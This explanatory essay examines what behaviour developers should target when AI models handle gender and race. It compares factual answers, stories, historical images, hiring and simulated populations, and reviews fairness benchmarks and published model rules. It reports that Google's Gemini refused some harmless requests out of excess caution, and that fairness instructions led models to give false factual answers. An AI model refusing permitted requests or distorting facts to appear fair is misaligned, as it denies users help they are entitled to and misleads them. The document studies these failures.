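An *alignment target* is the behaviour that developers aim to produce in a model. No single rule about gender, such as "match the workforce" or "show men and women equally", suits every request. Someone who wants a statistic about beacon surveyors needs something different from someone who wants a bedtime story about one. The table lists six kinds of request and the standard that best suits each.

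| Kind of request | Example | Standard with the best claim |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | "What share of Northland's beacon surveyors are women?" | Accuracy |
| Prediction about one person | "A surveyor called Robin is coming tomorrow. Man or woman?" | Accuracy and coherence |
| Allocation decision | "Which of these applicants should we interview?" | Fairness, using accurate predictions |
| Open-ended story or image | "Write a story about a beacon surveyor." | Fairness, across many outputs |
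| Historical depiction | "Draw a Northland survey crew from twenty years ago." | Accuracy |
| Simulation of a population | "Invent 1,000 surveyors to test our product on." | Accuracy, across all the outputs together |

### Factual questions and difference awareness

Women are 20% of Northland's beacon surveyors this year, so a model that answers 50% is wrong, however good its developers' reasons. Yun and colleagues would point out that somebody chose the country, the year and the source of that figure. The model can address this by naming all three. If the figure measures something other than what the user asked about, as when arrests are used to measure burglary, the model should explain that too, but it has no reason to change the number.

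Models sometimes get facts about groups wrong by treating the groups alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They argue that fairness research encourages such mistakes by treating every distinction between groups as unfair. Of the 37 language-model fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 took this approach, so a model could do well on them by ignoring group membership.

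Bias tests can be divided into three kinds. A *descriptive* test concerns facts, such as whether women are underrepresented among beacon surveyors. A *normative* test concerns values, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit women. A *correlation* test doesn't specify whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be, as when a model completes a sentence beginning "The woman worked as". More than half of existing benchmarks have been correlation tests, which can reveal a pattern but can't show whether it violates a factual or a normative standard.

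Wang and colleagues built four descriptive and four normative benchmarks, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. For half of the questions in each benchmark, the right answer picks out one group. For the other half, the right answer is that the groups are alike or that nobody should distinguish between them. They use two metrics:

DiffAware = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

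CtxtAware = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none is called for)

Random guessing scores one third on both. The table shows four invented models, each answering 1,000 questions of each type.

| Model | Correct distinctions | Distinctions made where none is called for | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never distinguishes | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
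| Always distinguishes, and picks the right group if there is one | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 600 | 250 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Mixed, but more reluctant | 300 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

A model that never distinguishes between groups would be rated perfectly fair by most older benchmarks, but here it fails half the questions. The reluctant model has a better CtxtAware score than the mixed one but a much worse DiffAware score, so an auditor needs both scores.

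Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

They then added instructions that researchers had proposed for reducing bias, such as a request for an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes. In three of the larger models, these instructions lowered DiffAware on every benchmark except one about which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trying to be less biased may have preferred granting asylum to one group over denying it to both. DiffAware fell most on the normative questions, but models also abandoned correct facts. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation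 would answer that neither sex was when told to be fair.

Some of this decline may just be models following instructions, since one instruction said it was illegal to take any protected characteristic, such as religion or sex, into account. But companies that add such an instruction to every conversation will still get the same false answers. The opposite instruction, which encouraged models to notice differences, raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

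The normative benchmarks are open to a different objection. In one of them, the correct answer is that there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, which someone who opposes affirmative action would mark wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this objection and advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share, and generally not to average the scores.

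### Predictions about one person

If the model knows only that Robin is a beacon surveyor from Northland, there is an 80% chance that Robin is a man. If the user adds that Robin joined the occupation last year, the chance falls to 50%. The accuracy and coherence standards both require the model to revise its estimate. A good answer would also leave the question open, such as "probably a man, but one in five is a woman" in the first case, because Bolinger, Basu and Gardiner all object to treating the likelier answer as settled.

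In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead recommend different targets for objective and subjective queries. They collected 19 American statistics, including employment, crime and life expectancy, broken down by sex, race or both. An objective query asks which group has the highest or lowest rate, and the model should give the factual answer. A subjective query describes a situation and asks the model to choose between people described only by name, age, sex and race. In one, a supermarket guard considers which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. Huang and colleagues think a model should stay neutral on such queries "by answering randomly".

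They measure factuality by accuracy and part of fairness by entropy, which they rescale so that 1 means that the model names every group equally often. They prove that these two measures limit each other. Suppose a question has *k* options and the model picks the right one with probability *a*. Entropy is highest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong options, which gives:

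maximum entropy = [−*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*) ÷ (*k* − 1))] ÷ log *k*

At 80% accuracy, entropy can't exceed 0.72 with two options or 0.52 with four. A model that is always right has an entropy of zero.

The proof applies only when an auditor scores the same set of answers for both accuracy and variety. It doesn't limit a model that answers every factual question correctly and gives varied answers to a different set of questions. A model could answer "men" every time someone asks which sex is more common among beacon surveyors, write about women in half of its stories, and score perfectly for accuracy on the factual questions and for variety on the stories.

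Huang and colleagues' own results come close to this. GPT-4o was right on 96% of the objective queries about sex and scored 98 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective ones. No model got more than 55% of the objective queries about race right, but fairness can't explain those errors. GPT-4o's fairness score on the same queries was only 3.5, meaning it gave nearly the same answer each time, and it was often wrong.

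Most of the trade-off disappears when researchers score the two kinds of query separately. It remains when a single answer must meet both standards, such as an insurance price that must reflect risk and also treat men and women alike. Fairness criteria also still conflict with each other when groups have different base rates.

The fairness score also has a flaw, because a perfect result on either of its two parts gives a perfect total. One part is entropy, and the other measures whether the model gives the same mix of groups when asked for the highest rate as when asked for the lowest. Huang and colleagues accept that a model answering "male" to everything would therefore count as fair. So would an image generator that drew only men. In their image tests, Midjourney scored 99 for fairness between the sexes and DALL-E 3 scored 96, although DALL-E 3's images had the more even mix.

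Random answers are also a poor target when the base rate is informative. Huang and colleagues correctly argue that a high crime rate in a group doesn't make every member more likely to commit a crime, but group membership still changes the best estimate when it is all the model knows. Suppose exactly one of two people, a man and a woman, is a beacon surveyor. Guessing the man is right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess.

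The case against guessing by group is much stronger for the supermarket guard. With the earlier figures of 2 robbers per 1,000 people in one group and 1 per 1,000 in the other, any shopper the guard picks is at least 99.8% likely to be innocent. Picking at random would spread false suspicion more evenly, but the person picked would still almost certainly be innocent. The model should refuse to choose and explain that the descriptions reveal almost nothing about who is a robber, an answer that can't get credit on a test that forces a choice.

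For a medical question, a random answer could do harm. Several of the 19 statistics concern health, including deaths from COVID-19, and the descriptions include each person's age. A model asked who is most at risk should choose an 80-year-old over a 20-year-old. Since the test assigns the descriptions at random, a model that always chose the oldest person would still choose each race and sex about equally often. The high fairness scores therefore show that race and sex had little average influence on the choices, but not that the models answered randomly or that they should.

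In some versions, the prompt first stated which sex and race had the highest and lowest rates. GPT-4o then picked someone of the highest-rate sex 66% of the time (50% by chance) and someone of the highest-rate race 50% of the time (25% by chance). Huang and colleagues class this as a cognitive error. It is an error if better evidence was available, such as a pupil's marks or a patient's age. If nothing else distinguished the people and the model had to guess, favouring the group with the higher rate would be correct. However, the prompt gave only the ranking, so the real difference might have been tiny.

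### Allocation decisions

The 20% figure has almost no bearing on which applicants to interview, because it describes who holds the job, and an employer needs to know who would do it well. Most surveyors are men, but among the trainees, women are more likely than men to pass the licensing exam. A hiring model that prefers men because they hold most of the jobs fails the accuracy standard, whether or not it is also morally objectionable.

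When group membership does predict performance, the fairness standard should take priority, because the generalisation harms applicants and the law often forbids it even when it is true, as in the pension case. Accurate predictions still matter, because an employer who ignores them will turn away qualified people from every group. Hedden would put more weight on calibration, and people who favour equal selection rates would put less, so a developer has to specify which fairness criterion the model should meet.

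Treating people differently is sometimes fair. Wang and colleagues' legal benchmark includes a synagogue that may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. It also includes a clothing shop that bans headwear. The shop can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but American law requires it to make reasonable allowance for a hijab. Wang and colleagues also criticise an existing benchmark for requiring a person to be equally willing to date people of any age or gender.

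A developer can't judge an allocation by the model's output alone. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) traces unfairness through the model, the system around it and society. A program that detects melanoma may be more accurate on lighter skin, and the difference can grow once people use its results to make decisions. In hiring and policing, the people who read a model's output vary in how sceptical they are and how free they are to overrule it. If recruiters accept a model's low ratings of women but question its low ratings of men, their decisions will be unfair even if the ratings are fair.

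### Open-ended stories and images

A story about one beacon surveyor isn't a claim about the workforce, so the lead can be a woman or a man without error. The accuracy standard applies only weakly, to readers who take many stories together as a picture of the occupation. The fairness standard matters more because a widely used model produces a great many stories, which together affect whom readers can imagine in the job.

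It is easier to identify unfair targets than to choose the fairest one. If none of 100 stories has a woman surveyor, the model has left out a fifth of the occupation, and even someone who wants stories to match the workforce should object. It is harder to choose between 20, which gives readers a true impression, and 50, which doesn't pass on the results of past exclusion. Researchers are divided too. Van der Linden and colleagues compared invented workers with labour statistics, while Contreras ranked image generators by how close they came to an even split.

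Wang and colleagues recommend giving the choice to the user, as Google Translate does with Turkish pronouns. A chatbot could offer two openings for the surveyor story. Many users won't want to choose, though, so the developer still needs a default. Post-training can greatly change the share of women, so a developer who ignores the question is still making a choice. The developer should measure the share after training, decide whether to keep it, and publish the decision. A user who asks for a particular kind of character should get it, whatever the default is.

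### Historical depictions and the Gemini images

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that its image generator drew black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. Other pictures showed popes and America's founders as people of the wrong race or sex. Later that month, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google executive in charge of search, explained the failure the next day. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan defended the original aim for general requests because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see several ethnicities. But he said that someone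 who asks for a white veterinarian, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Google promised extensive testing before it let Gemini generate pictures of people again. It restored the feature in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first for paying subscribers.

Google had applied a target meant for open-ended pictures to historical ones. A person who asks for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 is asking to see what such soldiers looked like, so the accuracy standard applies, much as it does to a question of fact. The pictures had no obvious benefit under the fairness standard either, because they showed people of colour as members of a regime that persecuted them.

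A historical picture can be accurate without showing the majority. The German army had a legion of Indian volunteers, and a picture of that legion should show Indians. Across pictures of Northland's surveyors of twenty years ago, the target is 5% women. If newspapers of the time photographed men almost exclusively, a model trained on their photographs would show too few women, and a developer who raised the share of women to 5% would make the model's pictures more accurate.

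The main dispute is over requests that use history without trying to reproduce it. A theatre director may cast actors of any race as America's founders, and a novelist may want a Viking age that never existed. If the user explains such a purpose, the request is for a story, and the model no longer has to match the historical figures. Wang and colleagues report a case where ignoring race had the opposite result from the Viking pictures. Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, to play the last emperor of China.

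### Simulating a population

Some users want invented people to stand in for real ones. If a company asks for 1,000 invented beacon surveyors to test a product on, about 200 should be women. Random draws would usually produce between 175 and 225. A set of 1,000 men would be useless for this purpose, even though "man" is the best guess for each surveyor.

The auditor should compare combinations of traits with the official figures, especially the combinations that matter for the decision, because a model can get the total for each trait right and still get the combinations wrong. Among 1,000 real surveyors, 200 are women, 200 are recent recruits, and 100 are both. A model that assigned sex and length of service independently would still produce 200 women, but only about 40 of them would be recent recruits. A company that tested its product on the simulated recruits would mostly hear from men.

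A developer can avoid much of the problem by drawing each person's sex, age and length of service from official tables and having the model write only the rest. The model may still distort what it writes. For example, van der Linden and colleagues found almost no pay gap between the men and women that four models invented.

If a group makes up 0.5% of the population, a random set of 100 people will contain none of its members about 61% of the time. A researcher who wants to learn about the group can deliberately include 10 of its members, then reduce the weight of their answers in the overall results to match the group's true share of the population.

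A researcher who wants to know whether a new policy would narrow the pay gap has to start with the gap that exists, though some people will object that a simulation with accurate figures reproduces injustice. A better objection is that the simulated people may not think or behave like the real ones. When GPT-4o played Russia on the Security Council, for example, it voted against far more drafts than Russia had. A simulation can include the right number of people from each group and still give every member an exaggerated version of the group's views.

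### Targets that developers and governments have written down

The table compares four targets that developers and governments have published for models: OpenAI's Model Spec as revised in October 2026, the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the American executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* of July 2025, and the European Union's AI Act as adopted in 2024.

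| Text | Accuracy standard | Fairness standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Truthfulness, and objectivity by default | Care for the people affected, and respect for social norms |
| Anthropic's constitution | Truthful and calibrated statements | Fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups, among other values |
| US executive order | Truth, historical accuracy and objectivity | Neutrality between ideologies |
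| EU AI Act | Representative data, as free of errors as possible | No discrimination that EU law prohibits |

The coherence standard plays little part in any of them, although calibrated probabilities have to be coherent.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the company's guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not adopt one merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it. A user who sounds hostile to women surveyors should therefore get the same 20% as everyone else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach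 to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company not to compromise objectivity in its own products through system messages, the instructions a company gives a model before the user's.

Earlier versions also combined the two standards. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the 2024 version, listed both taking an objective point of view and encouraging fairness among the default behaviours. The October 2025 version addressed allocation with the example of a user who wants an advert for a roommate. OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to leave out "no white people", because race is a protected characteristic under its rules against hateful content, but to write "no parents" if asked.

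The revised Spec is less helpful for the surveyor stories. A user who asks only for a story has expressed no intention about the character's sex. Objectivity might mean 20 women in 100 stories, while care for the people affected might mean 50. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the five values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

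Writing down a target also doesn't ensure that a model meets it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In an earlier evaluation by OpenAI, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. These rates cover the whole Spec, so they don't measure how often a model departs from objectivity or treats groups unfairly.

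*SpecEval* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's detailed behavioural guidelines with Anthropic's practice of training models against a constitution of principles. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened the difference between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. The constitution's honesty rules distinguish sincere assertions from performances, such as role-play or a persuasive essay the user requested. Claude would break those rules by telling a user that half of all beacon surveyors were women, but not by writing 50 stories about women.

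This distinction fits the difference between factual questions and stories, but it leaves the mix of characters in a story to Claude's judgment. The constitution lists fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups among many values to weigh, without ranking them. It is firmer about allocation, and bars companies from using Claude to discriminate illegally against users of the products they build on it.

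The American order applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It cites the Gemini pictures as a reason for two requirements. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts, giving priority to historical accuracy and objectivity. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas. Its main example is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as including the distortion of facts about race or sex and the manipulation of how often each race or sex appears in outputs.

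The two requirements agree about the black Vikings but can conflict in other cases. The order also counts using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the dogma. If a user asks what research has found about discrimination in hiring, a truthful model has to report the field experiments that found it and may need those concepts to explain the debate. The rule about representation can also conflict with accuracy. If a model describes only men as surveyors, a developer who raises the number of women to 20 in 100 changes how often each sex appears but also makes the descriptions more accurate. The order doesn't settle whether this counts as manipulation.

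The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the order in December 2025. It directs agencies to write both requirements into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and descriptions of the model. It also calls for a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. The guidance sets no reference distribution for people in stories or pictures, so a vendor and an agency that agree neutrality is required could still disagree about which distribution the surveyors should follow.

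The EU's AI Act sets rules on biased data for systems it calls high-risk, which include many programs for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act allows them to process sensitive personal data for this when strictly necessary, since measuring a gap between ethnic groups requires knowing people's ethnicity.

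These duties can conflict when the past was unfair. Suppose an employer rejected most qualified women for decades and now trains a hiring model on its own records. The records may represent its past decisions perfectly, so the model may learn to reject women. The conflict eases if "representative" refers to future applicants rather than past hires, a reading the Act supports by tying the requirement to the system's purpose. But the records still show whom managers favoured, not who would have done the job well, and adding more women's applications wouldn't correct that.

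A chatbot's stories usually fall outside the high-risk rules, but the EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, explains that developers who sign it commit to describing, in their reports on a model, how they intend it to behave. The description must cover the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise different principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. A developer could meet this commitment with a target of either 20 or 50 women surveyors, but would have to explain which principle takes priority when accuracy and fairness conflict.
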